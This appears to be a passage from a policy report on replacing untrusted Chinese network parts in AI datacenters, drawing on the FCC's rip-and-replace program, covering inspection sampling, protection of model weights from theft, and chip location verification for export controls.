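Once an operator has its trusted parts, it must install them without breaking the site and then convince an outsider that the old parts are gone. Proving removal is harder, because a badly installed part soon causes errors, while an untrusted part that a technician overlooked keeps working as before. The telecom program has a similar weakness. Its reviewers check every invoice, yet at least two carriers lost track of some of the equipment they were supposed to destroy.

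### The work on one section

These are the steps for a section of 5,000 accelerators and 25,000 optical transceivers, which would be out of use for about three days. Switches and management controllers need the same steps but take longer.

1. **Take the section out of service.** Staff save the progress of any training run, move the work elsewhere and turn off the section's network links in software. They should then wait an hour or so before unplugging anything, in case another part of the site depends on the section for storage or logins. If it does, errors will appear there, and staff can turn the links back on at once. They should also note each link's error rate, so that they can later tell new faults from old ones.
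2. **Swap the parts.** For each port, a technician scans the old module's serial number, removes the module, cleans the fiber and scans in the new one. A dirty fiber leaves the link dead or weakens the light at the far end. If someone plugs a fiber into the wrong port, the switch detects a different neighbor from the one on the wiring plan. A skipped module causes no fault, so the only sign of it is a port with no new scan.
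3. **Update the firmware.** New parts arrive with whatever version the factory installed. A mismatch can make a switch reject a module or make a link drop now and then, and an interrupted update can leave a part unable to start. New management controllers also need new passwords, because the old ones may still hold the previous passwords when they leave the building.
4. **Test under load.** Some links work when idle and fail once the machines heat up, so staff run everything at full speed for a day. Fast optical links correct small errors automatically. A bad one may therefore deliver all its data intact while correcting far more errors than its neighbors. Staff should also repeat a short training job from before the swap and compare its speed and results.
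5. **Return the section to service.** The operator starts with small jobs. If the new parts fail in large numbers, the quickest remedy is to put the old ones back, so the operator should keep those locked up until the section has run normally for perhaps a week.
6. **Reconcile the serial numbers.** Staff compare their scans with the purchase records and with what the parts report electronically. Typing errors and missing modules show up here. Staff also have to clear out the spares, or a technician may repair a link months later with an old module from a cupboard.
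7. **Destroy what came out.** The operator counts the old parts into sealed containers, and the disposal company counts them again. A difference between the counts means that something went missing on the way.

The load test only shows that a part does its job. A transceiver with a hidden function could pass it easily.

Crews working by section can also miss the upper-tier switches, which all the sections share. In a two-tier network, these switches hold about a quarter of the transceivers. If the operator does not assign them to a particular crew, each crew may assume that another is handling them.

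### Destroying the old equipment

Carriers in the telecom program must destroy their Huawei and ZTE equipment so that it can never work again, and keep documents that prove it. They may not sell working equipment abroad. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Best Practices for Equipment Disposal* (2021) sorts equipment into three categories:

- Equipment that processes and stores data, such as the servers that hold subscriber records. The carrier should wipe it, physically destroy it and then recycle it.
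- Equipment that processes data but does not store it, such as radio units. The carrier should destroy and recycle it.
- Equipment that does neither, such as cables and cabinets. The carrier can simply dismantle and recycle it.

In a datacenter, storage drives and management controllers would fall into the first category. Most transceivers would probably fall into the second, since they pass data on without keeping it.

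The FCC also recommends using an American disposal company registered with the State Department to handle defense goods. It advises carriers to keep a detailed inventory with a sworn statement, the dates and places of each shipment, the name of the transport company and a certificate of destruction. These practices are voluntary, but the FCC will accept the method of any carrier that follows them. Some carriers destroyed equipment before the guidance came out, and the FCC promised to take that into account, so their records may be less detailed.

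Transceivers would be easier to lose than base stations because they fit in a pocket, and more tempting to steal because other datacenters would want them in a shortage. If used transceivers sold for $200 each, the 500,000 from one large site would be worth $100 million. A removal order therefore needs to require destruction explicitly, or many of them could end up in other datacenters.

### How the telecom program checks the work

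The table shows the program's checks in order. The dates come from the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026) and apply to small carriers without extensions.

| Check | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Status update | Every 90 days | Progress and obstacles, with a signed statement that the update is accurate |
| Spending report | Twice a year | Money spent, with a detailed list of equipment removed and bought |
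| Final certification | By May 18, 2026 | A statement that the work is complete or still in progress |
| Last claims for payment | By September 5, 2026 | Invoices |
| Final spending report | By November 4, 2026 | All spending, compared with the original estimate |
| Site visit | Usually after closeout begins | Inspection by the program's administrator, Ernst & Young |
| Closeout | After the final spending report | Proof that the carrier paid its suppliers |

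A carrier that certifies that its work is still in progress has 60 days to file an updated certification.

Almost all of these checks rely on documents that the carrier supplies. Only the site visit lets an outsider see the equipment. Each of the 86 participants gets one, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Priority 1 Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026). This is better than visiting a few participants and assuming that the rest comply.

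The timing is a weakness, though. Ernst & Young announces each visit by letter and usually comes after the carrier has submitted all its claims and started closeout. By then the carrier should have destroyed the old equipment, so inspectors can look for leftovers and read the certificates of destruction, but they can't compare a certificate with the equipment it describes. The advance notice also gives a careless carrier time to remove whatever it missed, which is good for security but makes the visit a poor test of whether the carrier's certification was true when signed.

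A datacenter inspector should come earlier, while a section is out of service and the old parts are still in locked storage.

### The Inspector General's findings

The FCC's Office of Inspector General (FCC OIG), the agency's internal watchdog, names the telecom program as one of the areas it audits. In June 2026 the FCC told Congress that it had tightened its checks partly because of the Inspector General's recommendations, but it did not explain what the recommendations were.

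FCC OIG's *Status of Open Recommendations* (2026) lists the 39 recommendations that the FCC had yet to carry out at the end of September 2025, and none mentions the telecom program. Fourteen come from yearly reviews of information security, nine concern data on rural broadband subsidies, eight concern improper payments in other programs, and the rest concern privacy, spending data and the management of the FCC's own equipment. The Inspector General may have made its recommendations about the telecom program later, or the FCC may already have carried them out, since it closed 18 others in the six months to that date. There seems to be no published audit of the program itself, so outsiders have to judge it mostly from the FCC's own reports and enforcement cases.

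The list does show that an outside test can contradict an organization's own report that its work is complete. The FCC had asked to close all 14 of the information security recommendations, but auditors tested the fixes and found that none was fully in place. Two of the recommendations concern how the FCC manages risks in its own supply chain, and one of those dates from March 2023. The FCC probably made these requests in good faith, as most carriers probably do when they certify that their work is complete.

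### Penalties

The FCC published its *Enforcement Bureau and Wireline Competition Bureau Joint Enforcement Advisory for Rip-and-Replace Program* (2026) on March 17, 2026, seven weeks before the main deadline. The advisory warned carriers to document what they paid project managers, keep proof of disposal, let inspectors in and store all their records for ten years. A carrier that could not produce its records might have to repay everything it had received, and might also lose access to other FCC programs or face a criminal investigation.

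Penalties since then have been far milder. Stealth Communications, which runs a fiber network in New York, had received $38 million from the program. Inspectors arrived on November 18, 2025, for scheduled visits to six of its sites, and Stealth refused to let them into two. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Stealth Communications Services, LLC* (2026), the company's filings listed 67 pieces of covered equipment and 81 replacements at those two sites. The public version of the document leaves out Stealth's explanation, but the FCC wrote that the company had offered no evidence for it.

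In May 2026 the FCC proposed a penalty of $7,000 for each refusal. The total of $14,000 was less than 0.04% of what Stealth had received. The FCC could have proposed up to $188,491 for each refusal, and it kept the option of recovering the $38 million. Inspectors still had not seen the two sites six months after the refusals, which would be plenty of time to hide a problem.

The FCC has been stricter elsewhere. In July 2026 it proposed fines of $25,000 each against eight companies that had ignored its letters asking whether they were selling covered drone equipment in disguise, according to Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2026). The normal fine for ignoring a letter is $4,000, but the FCC proposed more because of the possible risk to national security. The same reasoning seems to apply to a company that keeps inspectors away from Huawei equipment.

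Two other carriers fell short at the disposal stage. One of them, a small broadband company called Texas 10, lost some of its covered equipment and never found it, but still stated in its final certification that it had removed and disposed of everything. When the FCC found out and asked for details, the company cooperated and offered to correct the form. It agreed in July 2026 to pay $10,000, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Texas 10, LLC* (2026). By then it had no operating income and was preparing to close.

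The other carrier, Utah Broadband, admitted it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

Nobody has shown that the missing equipment is in use anywhere, and it may well be in a landfill. The disposal rule was meant to remove that doubt, but in these two cases the FCC settled for a small payment and an admission.

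Penalties of this size would not influence an AI company. At $4 per accelerator-hour, a section of 5,000 accelerators is worth $20,000 an hour. If an inspection required stopping the section for more than 21 minutes, the company would save money by refusing the inspection and paying the $7,000 penalty.

### Why payment checks do not prove removal

The FCC reports that fewer than one in 1,000 of the program's payments have turned out to be improper. If those payments were of average size, they would total less than $1.5 million. Federal law treats improper payments as significant if they exceed $100 million, or both $10 million and 1.5% of a program's spending, so this total would be well below the threshold.

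But a payment check starts from an invoice, and nobody submits an invoice for a forgotten Huawei router, so the reviewers have nothing to examine. Texas 10 never asked for money to remove or dispose of its lost equipment, so its payments could all have been correct while its certification was false. Similarly, every invoice from Stealth could be accurate, and the FCC would still not know what was in the two closed sites.

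The low rate is also provisional because it counts only payments already found to be improper. Most site visits come near the end of a carrier's participation, and most projects had not reached closeout by mid-June 2026, so inspectors probably still had many sites to visit.

Payment records would be even less useful in a datacenter removal if the operators paid for the work themselves, because no government reviewer would see the invoices. The records would still help with counting, since an operator that removed 500,000 modules and bought only 480,000 replacements would have to explain the difference.

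### What serial numbers, firmware signatures and teardowns can establish

An inspector has three main ways to examine a part, and each answers a different question.

A serial number identifies a particular unit. If the number on an old module appears in the purchase records, in the technician's scan and on the certificate of destruction, the operator has a continuous record of that module. For a new module, the manufacturer can confirm that it made a unit with that number and shipped it to this operator. If two modules have the same number, at least one is a copy or has a false label. But a seller can fake both the label and the number stored electronically.

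A firmware signature is a code that a manufacturer creates with a secret key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the firmware and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show who made the chip that runs the firmware, or that the firmware is safe, because an untrusted company can sign firmware it wrote itself.

The check also has to come from outside the part, because a flawed controller can accept altered firmware as genuine, as Supermicro's did. An inspector should copy the firmware through a separate connection where the hardware allows it and compare it with the manufacturer's reference copy.

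A teardown shows which chips are inside a unit. It is the only one of the three methods that could reveal a listed company's chip in a module with a trusted brand, correct serial number and valid firmware, but it usually destroys the module.

| Method | What it can establish | How someone could defeat it | Parts to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Which unit this is and where it has been | False label or rewritten memory | All |
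| Firmware signature | Who approved the firmware and whether anyone changed it | Stolen key, or a part that reports false results | All that allow it |
| Teardown | Which makers' chips are inside | A change inside a genuine-looking chip | A random sample |

The FCC's drone cases suggest that disguised equipment is a practical concern. According to Pillsbury, published articles indicated that some of the eight companies' products were exact hardware copies of covered equipment. A search for the listed maker's name would have missed them. If the same happened with transceivers, probably only the firmware or a teardown would reveal it.

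### How many parts to check

Inspectors can't take apart every transceiver, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. The chance that they find at least one untrusted part is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p × d)^n

Here p is the share of parts that are still untrusted, d is the chance that an inspector recognizes an untrusted part when checking it, and n is the number of parts in the sample.

Suppose one module in 1,000 is still untrusted and inspectors recognize every untrusted module they check. Each check then has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing, so the chance that n checks all find nothing is 0.999^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one untrusted module, that must fall to 0.05, which takes n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 checks. If inspectors recognize only half of the untrusted modules they check, they need about twice as many checks.

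| Share still untrusted | Inspectors recognize all | They recognize 8 in 10 | They recognize half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 370 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,700 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,000 | 60,000 |

The size of the site hardly matters. A sample of 3,000 works about as well for 5 million transceivers as for 500,000.

The checks are cheap compared with the replacement. Checking the labels and electronic records of 3,000 modules takes 750 hours at 15 minutes each and costs about $75,000 in labor. If inspectors took all 3,000 modules apart, replacing them would cost about $2.5 million, compared with $520 million for the whole job. Inspectors could check 150 modules in each of the 20 sections before that section returned to service, so the site would lose little extra computing time.

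Sampling has three limits. The first is that it can miss a small number of deliberately hidden parts. One module in 1,000 means 500 modules at this site. If only ten were left, inspectors would need to check about 129,000 modules for the same 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one were left, they would need to check 475,000.

Second, the sample has to be random module by module, because a crew that skips modules will often skip a whole rack. Inspectors may prefer to check whole racks to save walking. If the modules were spread evenly over the site's 1,390 racks, 3,000 of them would fill eight or nine. If the 500 leftovers were all in two racks, inspectors who checked nine racks would have only about a 1% chance of picking either one.

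The third is that a good disguise may work every time. The table assumes that inspectors who miss one untrusted module might still recognize the next. If a label check can't reveal the disguise, d is zero and no number of label checks will find the untrusted modules. The inspectors would have to take some modules apart.

The operator should check every management controller, not just a sample, because a single compromised one could be enough to steal model weights. The site has about 25,000 controllers. At half an hour each, the checks would take 12,500 hours and cost about $1.25 million. They would cost less if an inspector checked each controller while technicians already had the server open.

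### The evidence an outside judge should ask for

Nobody can prove that a site with millions of parts has no untrusted ones. An operator could reasonably be asked to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 of its transceivers come from the companies on a particular list, and that none of its management controllers do. A judge should ask for this evidence before accepting the claim:

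1. **The scope.** The operator provides the dated list of companies and the kinds of part that the claim covers.
2. **A list of every port and slot.** It should come from the site's design and a scan of the running network. A list of the parts that the operator replaced is not enough, because anything missing from the first inventory would be missing from that list too.
3. **An account of every old part.** The operator shows whether it has destroyed each one, stored it or lost it. In a job with 500,000 modules, a few admitted losses are more believable than a perfect record.
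4. **Manufacturers' shipping records.** These should match the serial numbers of the new parts.
5. **An electronic reading of every part that can report its identity.** The judge's own staff should take it after the operator declares the work finished.
6. **A random physical sample.** The judge picks the modules on the day. To estimate how often inspectors miss a disguised part, the judge can have someone plant a few without telling them, and then increase the sample to match.
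7. **Firmware comparisons and teardowns.** These should cover every supplier and every large batch.
8. **The right to return without notice.** An unannounced visit some months later could reveal old spares back in use. The penalty for refusing entry should cost the operator more than the downtime would.

AI companies can fairly object that an inspector who can open servers and connect equipment to management controllers could also steal model weights or tamper with a machine. The operator can reduce that risk by erasing the weights from a section before the inspectors enter, having its own staff watch the inspectors, and testing the section again after they leave. These precautions are another reason to inspect each section while it is already out of service.

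## What the timetable means for protecting model weights

An AI company could clear the Chinese optical transceivers from one large site before its next generation of models, but clearing every US site would probably take until 2031. Thieves could steal several generations of models in that time. A company can protect its weights sooner if it keeps the most sensitive ones at a few clean sites and limits what untrusted parts can reach everywhere else.

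### The dates that matter

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its models could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including weapons development and AI. A state that stole such a model could use it for its own research.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for RAND's level 5 is mainly meant for companies approaching this point. The draft's target is 2028 or 2029. In the talk *Security* (May 2025), Thiergart hoped for no more than three years, so the target may have slipped a little.

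The table compares these dates with removals that begin in January 2027.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models could automate top-tier research | Early 2027 at the soonest |
| One site clear of Chinese transceivers | April to July 2027 |
| Anthropic's target for its datacenter security goals | July 2027 |
| All US sites clear, if construction nearly stops | Mid-2028 to early 2029 |
| Companies able to reach level 5 | 2028 or 2029 |
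| All US sites clear, in stages | 2031 |

A staged removal would finish two or three years after the target date for level 5. A model trained in 2027 will probably be outdated by then, so completing the removal would mostly protect later models.

### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate research, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, which calls for source code audits of all hardware. Anthropic does not promise to meet this recommendation on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that the world could be less safe if careful developers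 paused while careless ones carried on.

Anthropic intends its current protections to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. Since May 2025, however, its security standard has not covered theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders whom a state has compromised, the people a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit (Anthropic, 2026).

In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of datacenters and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more datacenters of its own. It hopes to make most of the security improvements on its list by July 2027, but its models might be able to automate research before then. A plan it published in 2024 included a rule about buying hardware from vetted manufacturers, but that rule covered employees' computers.

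OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encrypted weights, approval by more than one person for access, staff screening and default limits on outgoing connections. It also mentions inspections of the buildings that host the models. It sets no rule for hardware suppliers and no target RAND level. In an early 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind planned only level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, according to Nevo. Some other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

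The companies may do more than they publish. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and a company could have strict rules for its suppliers without announcing them. But outsiders can't check whether a company follows rules it hasn't published.

### Plans for level 5 and for secure datacenters

The level 5 draft starts with the requirements that take longest to meet, such as buildings, hardware and trained staff. Thiergart and colleagues want a company to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to, which requires having all of these ready beforehand. They warn that nobody can add such capabilities to an existing site at short notice.

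Chips have the least flexible schedule. A chip maker has to include security features before it sends a design to the factory, so a company that asks for them afterward must wait for the next chip. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. It calls for companies to keep lists of approved manufacturers and, where the market allows, to have more than one supplier for each critical part. Companies would assess all suppliers against the same criteria, without excluding any country.

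Anthropic has started to test how such a site would work. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity its staff would lose without outside connections. It had put little effort into the matching physical security, but planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

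The US government has mostly worked on standards. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI datacenters and for keeping foreign adversaries' information technology out of the infrastructure that supports AI. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, included the level 5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a framework from the government's own AI standards center. NIST also listed supply chains and facility construction as topics. Congress has required the government to set security rules for the AI it buys, including rules for hardware and firmware, according to Eclypsium, which sells tools for meeting such rules.

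None of this pays for a secure datacenter. In late November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that the U.S. government should treat the security of leading AI labs as its responsibility. At present, the labs' security is largely a business decision.

### Why dilution does not protect weights

The shrinking share of untrusted parts does very little for model weights, because a thief needs only one copy.

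Suppose a company keeps its weights at ten sites with untrusted parts, and each has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year. If the sites are independent, the chance that at least one leaks is:

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

If the company then builds 90 perfectly secure sites, the old sites' share falls from 100% to 10%, but the chance of a leak remains 18%. If it removes the weights from eight of the old sites, the chance falls to 4%, even if it leaves every untrusted part in place.

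The risks of a leak at different sites may not be independent, since one flaw in a part they share could expose all the sites. In that case, the chance of a leak depends less on the number of sites, so deleting copies of the weights helps less. Deleting copies still costs far less than replacing hardware.

Dilution does have one indirect benefit, which is that a company with plenty of new, clean capacity can move its most sensitive models there.

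### A few clean sites or many stripped ones

The table gives the cost and lead time of five options for sites of 100,000 accelerators, unless otherwise noted. The lead times for the second, third and fourth options are rough guesses.

| Option | Cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the transceivers at a running site | About $0.5 billion | 3 to 6 months |
| Replace everything down to boards and power | About $2.8 billion, possibly up to $10 billion | 1 to 2 years |
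| Do the same for one section of 5,000 accelerators | About $0.14 billion | Several months |
| Use trusted parts in a site already planned | $0.1 billion to $0.5 billion extra | 1 to 2 years, when the site opens |
| Build level 5 sites from scratch | Tens of billions of dollars | 2028 or 2029 at the earliest |

Trusted parts cost least at a site that is still being planned, and security features in general are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. The report, which draws on interviews with and advice from 21 experts, also says that some features cannot be added later.

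A clean section could be useful much sooner. The weights of a trillion-weight model fit in the memory of fewer than ten modern accelerators, so a section of 5,000 could run hundreds of copies. The section would need its own upper-tier switches. It would also need separate power and cooling, unless the company accepted that someone who controlled the shared equipment could shut the section down. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to isolate shared power and cooling.

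The section would be too small to train a leading model, though, and moving a finished model there doesn't protect it if someone has already copied it from the training site. The training site therefore needs trusted parts most, ideally from its first day.

The figure of tens of billions comes from Nevo, who proposes that the US government fund and own level 5 sites, with companies helping to run them. He would begin with a study of whether existing sites are worth converting, followed by small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. The pilots could also host a model whose importance became clear only after training. Much of the cost of a full site would go to things that a removal order does not cover, such as physical defenses and counterintelligence.

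Even a site with no Chinese parts would fall well short of level 5, and its American management controllers would still need an audit. The site could do without some untrusted parts, such as cameras, microphones and wireless devices, which the level 5 draft bans from the rooms where people or machines can reach the weights.

A company worried about theft should therefore clear untrusted components from a section of a datacenter for its most sensitive existing model, and reserve trusted components for its next training site. Removing untrusted components from its other sites makes sense mainly as a defense against sabotage.

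Clean sites work best for models that only the company's own staff use. A company that sells a model to hundreds of millions of people has to run it at many sites, and some of those will have untrusted parts for years. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to generate more of their value through internal research, which would make it more practical to rely on a few clean sites.

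### Protections while untrusted parts remain

A company can make model weights harder to steal without replacing any components. Each protection that does this relies on a few trusted parts instead of many, but none of them prevents sabotage.

| Protection | Hardware it relies on | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption between machines | The network cards or accelerators that encrypt | Weights in a server's memory |
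| Confidential computing | Accelerators, CPUs and their firmware | Physical attacks and flaws built into the chips |
| Limits on outgoing data | The device that enforces the limit | Encryption keys, hidden radios and stolen drives |
| Isolated management network | That network's switches | Attacks from inside the server and timers set at the factory |
| Fewer copies of the weights | No particular part | The parts at the remaining sites |

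**Encryption between machines.** Network cards can encrypt some traffic today, but direct links between accelerators need chips that encrypt data themselves.

For links between sites, the level 5 draft requires two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. If each had a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that both did would be 0.25%, provided that the devices shared no chips or firmware. An operator could therefore use two suppliers it didn't fully trust. Thiergart and colleagues still aren't sure that long-distance links can withstand attacks by the strongest states.

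Confidential computing, which shields a processor's memory from the rest of the machine, could be the best interim defense against a compromised management controller. The controller could read only encrypted data from the server's main memory.

An attacker who controls the server may be able to combine several permitted operations to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design for Huawei's own AI chips. Or the company could run only larger blocks of code that it has checked as a whole. For the most sensitive uses, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes special hardware modules to protect weights where confidential computing is not secure enough. Neither approach would help if someone had tampered with the accelerator during manufacturing.

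**Limits on outgoing data.** A device at the edge of the protected area can cap how much data leaves per second, so that copying a model takes impractically long. With a limit of one megabit per second, a trillion-weight model compressed to 500 gigabytes would take 46 days to copy out. An attacker who used only 1% of that limit to avoid notice would need almost 13 years.

The same connection could carry about 2.7 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of ordinary output a day, assuming four bytes per token. That is plenty for an internal research team. A public service that produced a trillion tokens a day at one site would need about 370 megabits per second. At that speed, a thief could copy the model out in three hours, or in under two weeks using only 1% of the traffic. According to the draft, the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. The draft suggests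 sending out less, for instance by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers.

The cap also has to apply to every route by which data can leave. IAPS warns that weights can leave through the management network or a covert channel as well as the main network. Even with every route capped, an encryption key is small enough that it could leave almost at once.

**Isolated management networks.** The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that a break-in to the management systems can spread across a whole cluster. The operator can put the management controllers on a separate network with no route to the internet and let only a few checked computers connect to it. It also has to disable any second connection a controller has through the server's ordinary network port. These steps are fairly cheap and require little new hardware, so the operator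 has no good reason to wait for a removal order.

FAI also notes that inspecting traffic and dividing the network into zones are less useful inside a training cluster because of the volume of traffic. That makes a strict limit at the edge more valuable.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights only at the datacenter that trained it and perhaps a few others. The paper is about monitoring how people use AI, but keeping weights in fewer places also gives thieves fewer targets. The company would also have to find and delete backups and test copies, and it could no longer run the model wherever it has spare accelerators.

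An operator could isolate its management network and delete spare copies of the weights within weeks or months. Capping outgoing data may take longer because staff have to change how they work. Encrypted links between accelerators will mostly have to wait for new chips.

### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

Critics of hardware removal can argue that thieves have easier ways in. Nevo writes that software flaws cause a large share of data theft, and that people, who can be tricked, threatened or bribed, are among the most common targets. New transceivers at one site would cost $520 million, which could instead pay 1,000 security specialists $520,000 each for a year.

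Anthropic faced a small version of this choice in 2026. It postponed a deadline for its research on isolated networks by four and a half months to put the people and money into ordinary improvements across its systems. It expected these improvements to do more for safety, reasoning that security depends on the weakest link.

The usual reply is that a state attacker will use whatever path remains, such as the hardware once a company has fixed its software and screened its staff. Anthropic (2026) expects that the world's best-resourced attackers may target it at some point.

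An example with invented numbers shows when each side is right. Suppose that in a given year an attacker has a 20% chance of succeeding through insiders, 20% through software and 2% through untrusted hardware. The chance that at least one route works is about 37%. Removing the hardware risk entirely lowers it to 36%, while halving the software risk lowers it to 29%. If the company has already cut the first two risks to 2% each, the combined chance is 5.9%, and removing the hardware risk cuts it by a third, to 4%.

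So most companies today should address the risks from insiders and software first. The example even overstates the benefit of removing hardware, because it assumes that removal eliminates the hardware risk, including the risk from flawed American controllers.

The two sides disagree less once the cost is broken down by part, because the hardware work that protects most against theft is cheap. Replacing every management controller at a large site would cost about $18 million, and checking them would cost far less. A company that can afford 100,000 accelerators can pay for both this work and a good software security team.

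Lead times are a better argument for starting on hardware now. A company can fix a software flaw in days or weeks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. If a company waits until hardware is the weakest part of its security, it will have to run its most valuable models on whatever parts it bought years earlier. It should therefore tell chip makers which security features it needs and choose the suppliers for its next training site while most of its security staff are still working on software flaws and insider threats.

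## What the timetable means for governing compute

A government that regulates AI through chips needs accurate readings from hardware that other people own. Removing untrusted components can make those readings more reliable within its own country. It does much less for an agreement between the United States and China, because each would replace the other's parts with parts that the other distrusts. Rules for new chips would soon cover nearly all computing power, but the older chips they leave out would still be enough for a dangerous training run.

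IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sorts possible checks by whether they establish where a chip is, who is using it or what it is doing. Location checks are the easiest and the closest to becoming a legal requirement.

### Checking where a chip is

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has no reliable way to learn where a chip goes after its first export, according to an expert quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

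The leading proposal measures delay. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × response time / 2

Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so an answer within 5 milliseconds means the key is within 750 kilometers of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds this method harder to fake than GPS and precise enough for export controls. A version that needs only new software seems feasible and fairly cheap.

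This check works even if the network contains untrusted parts. A compromised switch or optical transceiver could delay the answer and cause a false alarm, but it couldn't forge the chip's signature. BIS would still have to trust the server and the chip's protection of its key. If a smuggler extracted the key, a small device in Singapore could answer in place of a chip running in Shenzhen.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, recommends delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. It describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial" and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. To avoid conflicts of interest, it proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers.

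A chip's location is also weak evidence of how it is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### The bills in Congress and Nvidia's own tool

Congress is close to adding three chip bills to its annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). He had not publicly supported them before (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). The final text could still differ from earlier drafts.

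The Chip Security Act would require location or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be anything from software to periodic audits of the building. The department could later require stronger mechanisms, but they might not take effect until four years after the bill's passage. If the bill became law this month, the first checks would be due by December 2027 and the stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

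The March version covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It does not cover chips in the United States or those already abroad that stay where they are. The effect is similar to a ban on new models.

Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two sensible criticisms of the draft. "Periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could move smuggled chips before inspectors arrived. The draft also allows but does not require the department to keep records of every exported chip's location and user, which a later treaty would need.

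Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips. If both work, China will have fewer new American chips, so American location checks will cover less of its computing power.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". However, Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's recent products support his account.

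On November 30, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software monitors over 100,000 accelerators, about as many as one large site contains. It estimates the chips' locations from response times and data the servers report, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The response times are better evidence because a compromised management controller might be able to falsify the servers' data.

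The software runs on chips already in use, but only if their owners install it, and smugglers have no reason to. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to senators on December 3 that computers with its chips are reaching China illegally (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He wrote in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company could stop smuggling alone. BIS may not be able to do much more, since it has very few resources for the task, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

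### Licensing chips to run

A location check can reveal a smuggled chip but can't stop it from working. Under a licensing scheme, a chip would run only with a current license, which is a small file signed by a regulator. Each license would permit a certain amount of computation. Once the chip had used up that amount, it would stop or slow down until its owner got another license.

James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024) argues that some existing chips could enforce offline licensing after a firmware update. They would need to reject unsigned firmware, block rollbacks to older versions and store the license securely. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 has these features. An attacker with laboratory equipment might still defeat the scheme, though probably not cheaply on thousands of chips.

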